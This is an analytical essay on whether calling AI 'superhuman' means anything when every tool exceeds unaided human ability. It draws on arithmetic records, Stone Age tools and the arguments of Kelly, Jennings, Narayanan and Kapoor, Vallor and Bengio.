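# Does "superhuman AI" mean anything if every tool exceeds unaided human ability?

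## The argument from tools and the comparisons it depends on

"Superhuman" describes anything that does better than people at some task or set of tasks. Writers on artificial intelligence apply it to programs that play chess and Go, systems that read X-rays, and future machines that would outdo everyone at almost everything. The argument from tools is an objection to this usage. Humans and their ancestors have for well over a million years made tools that exceed unaided human ability. If doing better than people is enough, a stone hand axe and a pocket calculator are superhuman too, and the word does not distinguish AI from other tools.

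The objection appears mostly in popular writing, often in a sentence or two. A 2019 post on the blog of the Netherlands eScience Center, a research-software institute, starts with animals, noting that farmers used oxen for their strength and dogs for their sense of smell thousands of years before computers. It then cites writing, which stores memory outside the head, and electronic calculators, which surpassed everyone at arithmetic long ago without causing alarm. AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon* argues that if superintelligence means exceeding human intelligence, a basic calculator already has it.

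Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. A superhuman thing is one that exceeds human ability.
2. Every tool exceeds unaided human ability at something.
3. So every tool is superhuman.
4. So calling AI superhuman does not distinguish it from other technology.

The last step does not require AI to be a tool. If "superhuman" is true of every axe and abacus, it cannot distinguish AI from them. Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to challenge an earlier step, and the obvious target is the mismatch between the first two lines. Line 2 is about the *unaided* human, meaning a person working without artefacts, but line 1 has no such restriction. The argument is valid only if line 1 means "exceeds unaided human ability at something", which is a very low bar and possibly not what anyone meant by calling a machine superhuman.

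### Four tools

The hand axe, a stone flaked on both faces to leave a sharp edge, is the oldest of the usual examples. Early humans used it to butcher animals, and with only teeth and fingernails they would not have got far through the hide. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) dates the first known hand axes to about 1.75 million years ago and gives a statistical estimate of 1.82 million years ago for their origin. *The Origin of The Acheulean*, named after the toolmaking tradition that includes hand axes, describes a site at Olduvai Gorge in Tanzania, about 1.7 million years old, where such tools lay among the remains of butchered animals. Early humans at Boxgrove in southern England were still using hand axes for butchery some 480,000 years ago. The wear on the edges points to that use and to little or nothing else, according to *The earliest elephant-bone tool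 from Europe* (Parfitt and Bello, 2026).

Writing lets people exceed their unaided memory, just as an axe lets them exceed what their bare hands can do. *Memory and Mental Calculation World Records* credits Lance Tschirhart with recalling 456 digits in 2015 after hearing them once, at one digit per second, and Rajveer Meena with reciting 70,000 digits of pi the same year. An ordinary person with a pencil and enough paper can match the first feat and keep going, and a short paperback holds more characters than Meena recited. The internet makes the gap so large that measuring it seems pointless, since no one remembers more than a tiny fraction of what a search can find.

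The calculator is the most common example, probably because arithmetic looks more like thinking than cutting meat does. It is also the example with the best data, but the data support the argument less than one might expect.

### What a claim of superhuman ability leaves open

Whoever says "X is superhuman" has five things to settle, whether or not they notice. An inequality keeps them apart:

> score(X, t) > m × score(P with E, t), for every task t in R

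This is an analytical aid, not a formula from the literature. The symbols stand for the following.

- *R* is the **range**: the set of tasks over which X is supposed to beat people. It might be one kind of sum, all of arithmetic, or most of what anybody does at a desk.
- *P* is the people on the other side of the comparison: how many of them there are, and how skilled. An average adult, a world champion and a laboratory of fifty are all "human".
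- *E* is their equipment. With *E* empty, they are unaided humans. An **aided human** is a person, or a group, working with the tools normally available for the task, and then one has to say whether those tools include the very machine under test. *P* and *E* together make up the **baseline**.
- *m* is the **margin**, the factor by which X has to win. At *m* = 1 any lead will do. At *m* = 100 X must score a hundred times as high.
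- *X* is whatever earns the score. It can be the tool by itself, or a user with the tool in hand.

The word "score" hides a decision too. For sums, the natural choice is correct answers per minute, but it matters how correct they have to be. The blog post *1953 OARAC Computer* retells a publicity contest in which six adults squared a ten-digit number against a General Electric computer. They took between four and a half and eight minutes, and all six got it wrong. The computer took about a thousandth of a second. If only exact answers count, the six score zero and the machine wins at any margin anyone cares to name. If four significant figures are enough, someone with a slide rule could have had the answer in moments. (The phrase "for every task" is also strict, and a more forgiving version might ask for most tasks, or for an average.)

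An online essay, *Superhuman isn't well specified*, made part of this point earlier. Its "strength axis" concerns the skill of the people the machine beats, which is one half of *P*. The essay's example is CheXNet, a 2017 program for detecting pneumonia that outperformed three of the four radiologists in its study. Fewer than one person in a hundred is a radiologist, so CheXNet was better than 99% of humanity and better than roughly three quarters of radiologists. Is that superhuman? If only one radiologist could still beat the program and then retired, the program would go from second best to best without changing.

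According to the essay, chess is an easier case, where AI is superhuman however one looks at it. That is true for every choice of *P* but not for every choice of *E*, because a player with the same engine on a laptop can match the AI by copying the engine's moves.

The argument from tools uses the loosest settings available: *R* contains a single task, picked to suit the tool, *P* is anybody, *E* is empty, and *m* is 1. Almost everything people have made passes that test, and so does every useful AI system. Lines 1 to 4 are sound if "superhuman" is meant that loosely, but if it is meant more strictly, measurements have to determine whether a system qualifies.

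### One multiplication, several verdicts

There are at least four ways to multiply two five-digit numbers, such as 51,689 × 89,542, an example from ZME Science. The time each takes has been documented or can be estimated.

The record for mentally multiplying two five-digit numbers is about 5.2 seconds per product. Guinness World Records' *Fastest time to mentally multiply two 5-digit numbers (set of 10)* lists a time of 51.69 seconds for ten products, set by Aaryan Shukla in Dubai on 6 December 2024. Under the rules printed in *Memory and Mental Calculation World Records*, one mistake invalidates the set, the contestant may not write the numbers down, and the clock runs until the answer is on paper. The 5.2 seconds therefore include reading the question and writing out nine or ten digits. The two factors also stay on the screen throughout, so even this contestant is not quite unaided, because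 he does not have to memorize them.

The same product takes about 80 seconds with pencil and paper. The economist William Nordhaus uses this benchmark for hand calculation in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), drawing on an old calculator maker's monograph, other published estimates and his own tests.

The time for the pocket calculator has to be an estimate. Kieras (1993), in *Using the Keystroke-Level Model to Estimate Execution Times*, explains how to predict the time for a routine task by adding up standard times for its smallest parts, such as 0.28 seconds for each key press by an average typist and 1.2 seconds for each small mental act, such as taking in a value. Entering two five-digit numbers, a times sign and an equals sign takes twelve presses, or 3.4 seconds. Two mental acts, one for each number, add 2.4 seconds, for a total of 5.8 seconds. Copying out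 the answer, as Shukla had to, would take a few seconds more. Kieras's figures are for computer keyboards, so the true time could easily be a second or two more or less.

Lastly, a desktop PC from 2002, working alone, multiplies two integers in about a billionth of a second, according to *Blazing Speed*.

The table applies the inequality to these times. The "lead" is the baseline's time divided by X's time, so a lead above 1 means X is faster.

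| What earns the score (X) | People compared (P) | Their equipment (E) | Lead | Superhuman at m = 1? | At m = 100? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult with pencil and paper | Shukla | none | 0.06 | no | no |
| Typist with calculator | Shukla | none | 0.9 | no | no |
| Typist with calculator | ordinary adult | pencil and paper | 14 | yes | no |
| Typist with calculator | equally fast typist | same calculator | 1 | no | no |
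| Shukla with no tool | ordinary adult | pencil and paper | 15 | yes | no |
| PC of 2002, alone | Shukla | none | 5 billion | yes | yes |

Whether a calculator counts as superhuman depends on the comparison. A person using one easily beats an ordinary adult with a pencil, but loses narrowly to the best mental arithmetician on record, or by a wider margin if the answer has to be written down. By the standard of adults with pencils, that arithmetician, a teenager, is more clearly superhuman than the person with the calculator. Two equally skilled people with the same calculator tie, because a tool gives its user no edge over equally skilled people who also have it.

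"The best human" is not a fixed standard, even in a field with timed events and published rules, because performance changes over time and with the occasion. In 2005 the record for ten of these products was 3 minutes 6 seconds, or 18.6 seconds each, and on the estimate above an average typist with a calculator would have been about three times as fast as the record holder. Nineteen years of practice by a handful of enthusiasts removed that lead. World Mental Calculation's *Memoriad 2024* (2024) reports that Shashank Jain, the winner of the November 2024 contest, averaged just under 22 seconds for products of two *eight*-digit numbers. A month later Shukla averaged 15.5 seconds on the same kind of sum in a record attempt, according to Guinness World Records' *‘Human Calculator Kid’ shatters six world records with incredibly speedy mental maths*. Temperament may explain part of the gap. World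 Mental Calculation attributes a similar gap in the division event to the care that contestants take to avoid errors when a medal depends on it.

The table covers a fixed range of problems, and the order changes again outside that range. On the same day in Dubai, Shukla added a hundred four-digit numbers in 30.9 seconds. ZME Science says that keying them into a calculator would take a couple of minutes, which agrees with Kieras's figures, since 500 key presses at 0.28 seconds each take 140 seconds. Even an expert typist, at 0.12 seconds a key, would need a full minute. A person with a calculator is therefore much slower than the best unaided human at adding long columns of numbers. Multiplying larger numbers favors the tool instead. Futility Closet's *The Best of Times* (2005) relates that the nineteenth-century prodigy Zacharias Dase multiplied two 100-digit numbers mentally in 8 hours 45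 minutes, and that the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss thought a skilled mathematician with pencil and paper would need half that time. Gauss was guessing about a hypothetical mathematician, so the factor of two is rough. Pencil and paper take fifteen times as long as the best mental calculator at five digits but seem to be faster at a hundred.

So line 2 of the argument holds, but only because it says that every tool beats unaided people *at something*. It can take some work to identify the task and the people, even for a device as one-sided as a calculator.

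The bottom row needs separate treatment because its five-billion-fold lead over Shukla comes from a switch to scoring the chip alone. If a typist uses the same PC to find the same product, the ratio drops to about 0.9. The chip is as fast as before, but reading and typing now take up nearly all of the time.

### The axe on the ground

A hand axe cuts nothing by itself, so on its own it exceeds no human ability. At Olduvai, hominins used axes to open carcasses, and how well they did it depended partly on the hominin. In a review of the experiments, Key notes that modern volunteers with larger hands and stronger grips use hand axes more efficiently.

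In 1909 the Burroughs company, which made adding machines and had an interest in a favorable result, compared a clerk adding figures by hand with the same clerk using a Burroughs machine. The work took nine minutes by hand and a minute and a half with the machine. The clerk and the machine together produced that sixfold speedup. Nordhaus, who reproduces the comparison, also tried to use a variant of the arithmometer, a nineteenth-century calculator the size of an upright piano, and gave up after an hour without completing one addition. By his own benchmark of seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers by hand, he could have done about five hundred additions in that time.

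In Tokyo in November 1946, the US Army newspaper *Stars and Stripes* staged a match between an abacus and an electric calculator, and reported that the abacus had won decisively. According to Kojima's *The Japanese Abacus, Its Use and Theory*, Kiyoshi Matsuzaki, a champion abacus operator from the Ministry of Postal Administration, added fifty numbers in about 75 seconds. Private Thomas Wood, chosen as the most expert calculator operator in Japan, took about two minutes. Matsuzaki won four of the five events, losing only multiplication. From the addition result, Nordhaus calculates that a champion using an abacus is about four and a half times as fast as hand calculation. For someone at the lowest grade of the Japanese licensing examinations, he puts the advantage at about 10 percent. The match times and both estimates therefore measure a person using a tool, rather than the tool alone.

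This is a problem for line 2 as written. The evidence about axes and abacuses supports a different premise, that a *person with* a suitable tool exceeds unaided human ability at something. It follows that people with tools are superhuman, but not that the tools are. Reaching line 3 takes an extra rule, that a tool deserves the credit for whatever its user achieves with it. Ordinary talk often follows some such rule, as the headlines of 1946 did, and a long tradition in the philosophy of technology, which Philip Brey examines, treats tools as extensions of their users' faculties. But if the hand axe gets credit for the butcher's work, a fair comparison must also judge an AI system by what a person achieves with it.

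Some tools do not need the extra rule. Once a sum is entered, a PC multiplies without human help, so the one-nanosecond time can be credited to the PC alone, whereas an axe's cut always depends on the person using it. For machines like the PC, line 2 holds as it stands, by enormous margins but over a narrow range of tasks. The argument from tools is therefore stronger for the calculator than for the hand axe, although its broad scope depends on tools like the hand axe. If the calculator counts, then *some* older machines are superhuman by the loosest settings, and AI was not the first. This does not show that every tool is superhuman.

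There are four competing views of this argument. The first largely accepts it, holding that machines have always outdone people at one thing after another, so the word "superhuman" marks nothing new when applied to AI. The philosopher Shannon Vallor, in Noema's *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, would not apply the word to machines at all, because today's systems have no consciousness or feeling and so lack the most basic features of a human mind. Others would apply it to societies with tools, which can already do together what no unaided person could. A fourth view is that the word is sound once a speaker has specified the range of abilities and the margin, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom does in reserving "superintelligence" for an intellect far ahead of people in virtually every domain of interest.

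## The view that "superhuman" marks nothing new about AI

People who accept the argument from tools can easily answer anyone alarmed by superhuman AI by saying it is only the latest machine to outdo us. The strongest versions of this answer rest on three ideas, about the shape of intelligence, the equipment behind it and the power it brings. A person can accept one without accepting the others, and two of them contradict each other on how much speed matters.

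### Many abilities and no ladder

The best-known version is The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay by Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and other well-known people were then warning that machines might outthink and displace humanity, and nine AI specialists on a conference panel had all agreed that superhuman intelligence was inevitable and not far off. Kelly thought they wrongly treated intelligence as a single quantity, like loudness, with small animals at the low end, geniuses at the high end, and AI about to pass them all.

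Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence, as they could if intelligence were a single scale. According to Kelly, a squirrel remembers for years where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do, yet it does poorly at most other mental tasks. He says the same of machines. A calculator is far better than us at arithmetic and Google's memory is far larger than ours, but we don't call Google a superhuman AI because we do so many other things better. Kelly also argues from history that in the two centuries since the Industrial Revolution, machines *as a class* have come to beat the human body at running, lifting and precise cutting, yet no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. He expected AI to develop the same way, producing hundreds of "extra-human" kinds of thinking, each better than ours in some ways and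 worse in others.

The history is accurate, and the squirrel is a good answer to anyone who believes in a ladder. But Kelly also concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept, and that does not follow. Suppose there are a hundred separate abilities and no way to add them up. For most pairs of minds, the question of which is smarter then has no answer. It still has one when the same mind is ahead on all hundred. Mathematicians call this kind of ranking a partial order:

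> A exceeds B if A scores at least as high as B on every ability, and higher on at least one.

The rule needs no common scale. It leaves a squirrel and a person unranked, since each is better at something, but it would rank a machine that was better at everything above both. Kelly relies on the same comparison when he points out that no machine beats an average person at everything, because that claim can be true only if the comparison is meaningful. He also ends by admitting that he could be wrong and that the probability of a superhuman AI is greater than zero, which would make little sense if the idea were meaningless.

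So Kelly's case is better read as a prediction that machines will keep outperforming people at particular tasks, but no single machine will ever outperform them at every task. Some of the factual claims he based it on look less plausible now than when he made them.

Kelly argued that a general system cannot outperform specialized ones. He took this from engineering, where improving a design in one respect usually makes it worse in another, and he expected a do-everything mind to be mediocre throughout. That looked reasonable in the 2010s, when hospitals were buying programs that only predicted sepsis and courts were arguing over programs that only predicted reoffending. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, observes that general chatbots then overtook such programs. Good sepsis predictors still did not exist,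 but 76 percent of doctors in one study were using ChatGPT in clinical decisions. That figure may be inflated or include a lot of trivial use. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, cites an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12 percent of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. By either figure, some doctors were consulting the same system that other people use to translate letters and write software. Kelly's trade-off still applies mostly to energy use, since a pocket calculator multiplies with a tiny fraction of the electricity a chatbot needs.

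Kelly also reported finding no evidence that AI was improving exponentially by any measure. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, told him that the effort grew exponentially while the results rose one level at a time. METR, a group that tests AI systems, has since found exponential growth in at least one measure, the length of software tasks AI can complete, which doubles in a matter of months. A third claim, that only wet tissue like the brain's can produce very human-like thought at a useful speed, is harder to assess because it concerns how a machine thinks, and most of the evidence concerns how well it performs.

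Kelly's central observation still stands. No machine handles everything in an ordinary person's day, from the plumbing to the tax return, better than the person does. Even machines that work only with text and images still have uneven abilities, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) develop that point into a theory in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They agree with Kelly that intelligence is not a single linear quantity, and they expect even the most capable systems to fail sometimes at seemingly obvious tasks. Unlike Kelly, they conclude that if abilities come in strange combinations, a silly mistake does not by itself show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, any more than a high IQ test score shows that it is good at other things. Rejecting a single scale of intelligence therefore also means giving up the popular reassurance that a chatbot's blunder proves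 it is stupid.

### Better equipment for the same operations

Bernard Jennings reaches a similar conclusion from nearly opposite premises. He accepts that machines may outperform people across a very wide range of tasks, but disputes that this would make them superintelligent. He proposes the term "super-equipped intelligence" instead, meaning the same cognitive architecture with better resources and faster execution. In his view, researchers confuse capability amplification, which is doing more of what minds already do, with architectural transcendence, which would be thinking in some way that existing minds cannot.

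Researchers' reasons for expecting superintelligence do tend to be about equipment. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, points out that neurons fire at most a couple of hundred times a second while chips run at billions of cycles, that nerve signals travel at about 30 meters a second while electronic ones approach the speed of light, and that a brain runs on 20 watts while a data center can draw hundreds of megawatts. Legg compares AI with cranes and cars, which outdo the human body, to argue that human intelligence is no natural ceiling either. In the super-equipped argument, the same comparison supports a different conclusion, that a machine can far outdo people, as a crane does at lifting, without doing a new kind of thing.

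This argument requires a fixed set of mental operations, analogous to lifting, that no amount of equipment adds to. Jennings defines intelligence as the capacity to resolve incoherence under constraint, or roughly, to make incomplete or conflicting demands fit together with limited means. He holds that there are exactly eight ways to do this, which he calls modes. In his account, they arise from three types of constraint (resources, information and structure) and four mechanisms for resolving them (reallocation, reinterpretation, restructuring and reorganization).

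Combining a list of three with a list of four gives twelve possibilities, so the total of eight is justified only if there are good reasons to exclude four of them as impossible or duplicates. Both lists also have to be complete. The boundary between restructuring and reorganization is unclear, and a critic who merged the two would get a different total, as would one who counted deadlines as a separate type of constraint. Defenders of the scheme can challenge critics to describe a ninth mode, but the categories are so broad that anything a critic described would probably fit one of the existing eight. If so, the failure to find a ninth is weak evidence about minds.

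Even if there are exactly eight, a complete list of steps puts no useful limit on how they can be combined. Computing is a close parallel. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that a machine can carry out any computation using a handful of elementary steps, such as reading a symbol, writing one and moving along a tape. A payroll program and a program that beats the world chess champion both reduce to those steps, but nobody concludes that the chess program is a payroll program with better equipment, because the steps are put together differently. Jennings partly concedes the point when he writes that more computing power "changes which outcomes can be reached". The inequality in the previous section is a test of outcomes, so a super-equipped machine could pass it over any range and by any margin while remaining super-equipped.

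The argument is also compatible with much of what Bostrom means by superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to his book *Superintelligence*, covers the chapter on the ways an intelligence can be "super". One form is a mind that does everything a human mind can, only much faster. Another is collective superintelligence, in which many smaller intellects pool their work. Anyone who accepts that machines can be faster and can share what they know across copies has accepted that both forms are possible, so only a mind of higher *quality* remains in dispute.

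According to the super-equipped argument, any expert can explain anything to a motivated learner who has enough time. By this test, if nobody could understand a machine's output even in principle, given the time and the background, it would be noise, and we should not call it intelligent.

A proof from 2016 shows what is wrong with this argument. The computer scientists Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to prove that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot be sorted into two groups without putting some three numbers that satisfy *a*² + *b*² = *c*² in the same group. The proof filled 200 terabytes. Someone reading 1,500 characters a minute without sleeping would need about 250,000 years to finish it. The proof is not noise, since another program can check every step. If it counts as explainable in principle, because each step is simple and a person could follow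 them all given 250,000 years, then almost nothing could fail the test. If it is not explainable, then something can be correct and useful without anyone being able to grasp it, just as a chess move can win even if no human can say why.

The test rests on the respectable idea that humans may have crossed a threshold. A person who can follow any single step and write down the result can in theory follow any chain of steps, just as a general-purpose computer can run any program given enough memory and time. Unlike a dog, we may be able to do this. But real people run out of memory and time, and here Kelly disagrees with the test. He grants that all thinking is equivalent if one ignores time, and replies that in the real world time can be a matter of life and death. If we assume endless patience and paper, even the desktop PC of 2002 never outdid an adult with a pencil, though nobody competes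 for a job against such a person.

Jennings and Kelly both suspect there is a ceiling. Jennings derives his from the eight modes, while Kelly asks why humans might not already be at the maximum. The AI Futures Project compares placing the ceiling near the human level to learning that the fastest sprinter reaches 25 miles an hour and guessing that this is also the speed of light. In chess, at least, the limit turned out to be far above the human level.

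The super-equipped argument's warning about malfunctions still seems right. Jennings thinks ordinary malfunctions are dangerous enough to prepare for when they run at electronic speed across a whole civilization, and that a machine can cause a disaster without any alien form of thought. On his argument, then, dropping the word "superhuman" does not make the machines less worrying.

### Power in place of intelligence

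Narayanan and Kapoor's version, from April 2025, is the most careful of the three, and it bypasses the question of what intelligence is. It appears in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a long essay which argues that people should treat AI as they treat electricity or the internet. The relevant passage goes like this:

1. Intelligence is poorly defined as a comparison between species, and nobody can measure it on one scale.
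2. For AI's effects on the world, the property that matters is power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment.
3. Ancestral and modern humans differ little in biology. Modern humans are more powerful because of their knowledge, tools and technology, AI included.
4. In a sense, then, modern humans, who can alter the planet's climate, are "superintelligent" compared with people before technology.
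5. The fear of superintelligence is clearer without the word. Rising capability may give AI systems rising power, and rising power may lead to a loss of human control.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, but they consider it irrelevant whether the result is superhuman and focus on the two links in step 5. They argue that people who fear superintelligence have given up on the first link. These people assume that very capable systems will acquire great power, so they rely on alignment, which means building systems that do not aim to act against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead prevent capable systems from acquiring that power, through audits, monitoring, automatic cut-outs and the security rule that a program gets access only to what its task requires. They add that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people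 acting with its help.

In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor keep all this and are blunter about superintelligence, which they describe as incoherent or impossible depending on the definition. They repeat that human intelligence is special because of our mastery of tools, which is contingent, and that this has little to do with our biology. They concede in a footnote that the whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems develop better AI systems. They also say they have changed their minds about why AI *feels* so much more sudden than the personal computer or the internet did. They had attributed this to a cognitive bias, but now think there is a real reason. Dial-up internet reached people gradually, as prices fell, while a new AI capability reaches every user at once and each of them has to decide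 whether to adopt it. This difference is new, but it has nothing to do with AI exceeding human ability.

The argument depends mostly on step 3, which is hard to fault as history. People with brains much like ours lived for tens of thousands of years without metal, let alone engines, and no improvement in the brain explains the past three centuries. But human biology hardly varied over that time, so the record is no guide to what would happen if the ability to think and invent *did* vary. Similarly, a farmer who sows the same seed for twenty years while varying the fertilizer will not learn how much the seed matters. The one available comparison is with chimpanzees, which had the same millennia but did not develop advanced technology. Some mental difference must have allowed humans to accumulate it, though this could be a knack for learning from others rather than raw cleverness. The dispute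 is over whether AI is one more input, like the fertilizer, or a change in the seed, and the history of tools contains no earlier case of the second kind. The AI Futures Project instead attacks step 1, using a parody about whether machines can be larger than people.

Talking about power instead removes the word "superhuman" but not the question about AI, because the definition in step 2, the ability to modify *one's* environment, leaves open whose power it is. With a hand axe, it can only be the user's. Narayanan and Kapoor give a modern case that is nearly as clear. Automated devices in a nuclear plant react faster than any operator could, but each does one narrow job, and people remain in control of the plant. Their chess example is less clear, since they note that a human partnered with a program can hardly do better than defer to it. The human still moves the pieces, but the program chooses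 the moves.

They think that few real tasks resemble chess. They may be right, but step 5 is already about AI systems with more and more power, and their remedy is to keep such systems from getting it. The question is then who or what holds the power, not whether AI is superhuman. That is a better question, and nobody has had to ask it about a calculator. By their own account, the answer is not settled in advance. If a person must approve every action an AI takes, they write, the person tends to become a rubber stamp, or the company loses out to a less careful one. Handing over entire tasks will be an "ever-present temptation". They expect the market to resist it, because poorly controlled AI makes too many expensive mistakes, and they want regulation to help. Kelly had argued for another limit, that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new without a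 collider. All of these are forecasts about firms, governments and laboratories, and the fact that tools have always exceeded unaided human ability is not evidence for or against any of them.

### Only a difference of degree

Kelly, Jennings, and Narayanan and Kapoor all give reasons to think that AI differs from earlier machines only in degree. That may be true, but the size of the difference still matters a good deal.

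A large enough gain in speed can make new things practical even when the underlying operations stay the same. An abacus user at the lowest Japanese grade was about 10 percent faster than someone calculating by hand, while a PC of 2002 multiplies some 80 billion times as fast as a person with a pencil. Both devices do the same arithmetic, but a 10 percent gain only lets a clerk finish the same work a little sooner. In 1922 the mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson estimated that keeping pace with the world's weather would take 64,000 people calculating by hand, which was too many to be practical. Computers later made such forecasts routine using only operations that Richardson's clerks could have done. Similarly, steam can drive a locomotive and liquid water can't, even though, as defenders of the super-equipped view point out, both obey the same physics.

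Gradual change is not a good reason for calm either. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take over more of AI research bit by bit, and the AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no sudden jump. But the project's essay points out that the face of Mount Everest is also gradual and continuous, and you still wouldn't want to ski down it. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, similarly accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide says that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable, and that they expect profound effects. The objection would be decisive only if they had taken "normal" to mean "minor".

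*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, raises a harder problem for Narayanan and Kapoor. When engines replaced muscle, people moved to work that needed brains. If machines take over that work too, even by small steps, where do people move next? Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people will specify what AI systems should do and oversee them. They point to factories, where much of the work is now watching over machines, and to truck drivers, who also inspect the vehicle, secure the load, keep food cold and deal with the paperwork. Software that can drive on a highway does not do most of these tasks.

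This view holds as long as there are tasks that machines can't do. If a job consists of ten tasks and machines take over one every few years, the employer still needs a person after the ninth, and may even pay more for one, because the whole job now depends on the tenth. Once a machine can do that task too, the employer no longer needs anyone, even though the last improvement may be no larger than the others.

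## The view that no tool, AI included, is superhuman

Shannon Vallor, who holds a chair in the ethics of data and AI at the University of Edinburgh, would not call a machine superhuman if it felt nothing and cared about nothing, even if it beat us at every task in every job. Her objection is broader than Kelly's, which was that machines beat us only at one thing or another.

### Human, but more so

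Vallor argues in her 2024 Noema essay that "superhuman" means "human, but more so". A superhuman being has our powers and some extra ones, or has our powers to a greater degree. She says people don't use the word for something of a radically different kind that happens to beat us on some measure. Cheetahs and airplanes go faster than any runner, but nobody calls them superhuman. Superman can fly and move heavy things, but so can rockets and forklifts, respectively. Vallor thinks we call him superhuman because he also loves, grieves, hopes and doubts, and does so more deeply than we do.

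Her argument can be put in four steps:

1. A superhuman being has the basic human powers, and more besides.
2. Those powers include conscious experience, caring about things and moral understanding.
3. No AI system has these today, and neither does any other tool.
4. So no tool is superhuman, AI included, however well it performs.

Vallor and the people who use the argument from tools agree that if beating humans at something makes AI superhuman, it makes the airplane superhuman too. Those who use the argument accept that the airplane is superhuman. Vallor finds this absurd and concludes that beating humans at something is not enough to make a tool superhuman.

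Her argument depends heavily on step 3, for which she gives two reasons. One is that AI fails in ways that no thinking person would. In *How AI prevents progress*, a 2024 interview with New Humanist, she compared a language model to a mirror, which shows a face without having one. Her example was based on the old puzzle about ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. When researchers asked models only how to take a goat across, even the latest ones proposed a series of pointless crossings, as if the wolf and the cabbage were still there. She concluded that these systems only ever mirror common patterns.

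The claim that AI only mirrors common patterns in human writing is hard to maintain in 2026. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, list faster algorithms for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers) among the things AI has already produced. A method faster than the known ones would not have been a common pattern in what specialists had written. The mirror comparison also fits poorly with programs that learn by trial and reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) gives the example of Libratus, which beat champion poker players in 2017 using oversized bets that were not then part of top-level play.

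Her other reason is that AI has no experience, which better performance would not change. She told Nautilus in a later interview that thinking without experience is like water without the hydrogen. But Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, has suggested that language models can have feelings in a slightly different sense from ours. Vallor replies that he reaches this view only by reducing emotion to outward behavior. She is not opposed in principle to the idea that people might one day build a machine mind, so her conclusion is about current machines.

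### The exchange with Bengio

At a machine learning conference in September 2023, Vallor put her objection to Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and now warns that people may lose control of AI. She asked how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence becomes superhuman merely by solving problems faster. By her account, he interrupted to ask, "You don't think that your brain is a machine?" and then asked why a silicon machine could not perform all the computations that a brain performs.

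Vallor thought this missed the point. She doubts that computation fully explains the brain but allows that it might. She wanted Bengio to grant that people, whatever their brains are doing, have a much richer set of abilities than current AI. He would not at first, but he returned to her question later in the session in a more conciliatory mood.

Bengio and Vallor seem to have been answering different questions, he about what a machine could be and she about what the present ones are. They are closer than the exchange suggests, since she accepts that machine minds are possible and he had conceded, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, that AI was still missing fundamental pieces. Their real disagreement is over how to define "superhuman". Bengio's FAQ calls an AI superhuman if it "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks", without mentioning what the AI is like inside. His slides for a talk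 a month after Vallor's essay appeared, *Catastrophic AI risks and the governance of AGI projects* (2024), still define artificial general intelligence (AGI) by performance, as AI at or above the human level on most tasks.

Vallor replies that if outperforming people at tasks is enough, there have been superhuman computers since the Second World War, when the British machine Colossus became the first computer to crack a code faster than people could. The psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar point in a debate on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog. He wrote that if superintelligence means very high IQ scores, it has existed since the 1970s, because a few lines of code could already recall strings of digits far better than any person.

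Bengio can answer that Colossus did only one thing, while his definition requires a vast array of tasks. Vallor anticipates this reply, which does answer the Colossus example. Her objection to a wide range of tasks is that not everything a person does may be a task. Playing with your child is intelligent behavior, but if you treat it as a search for the most efficient solution, she says, "you're doing it wrong." A robot might keep the child better amused by every available measure, but the child would still not have spent the afternoon with a parent. Adding more tasks to the definition doesn't answer this objection, because part of what matters is who is doing the activity and whether they care.

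### Being superhuman and superhuman performance

"Human, but more so" only partly matches how people use the word. Merriam-Webster's entry for *superhuman* lists two meanings. The first is "being above the human", or divine, as in superhuman beings. *Super takes off* (Oxford University Press, 2021) traces this meaning to 1599, when a writer credited women with "super humane and angelicall natures". Angels fit Vallor's definition fairly well, since they are supposed to have minds and to care about things. The second, broader meaning is exceeding normal human power, size or capability, as in a superhuman effort. Under this meaning, the word can also describe anything that *has* such power, which would include a forklift.

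AI researchers mostly use the broader meaning, and have for years. The 2017 abstract that introduced AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and related games, reported "a superhuman level of play" (quoted in *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy*, 2025). Other researchers apply the adjective to the program itself. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) present a "superhuman AI agent" that plays only one game, an online war game in which players see only the ground near their own territory. After a week's training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players, though it lost about a quarter of its games against one (189 wins to 67) and over a third against the other (32 to 18).

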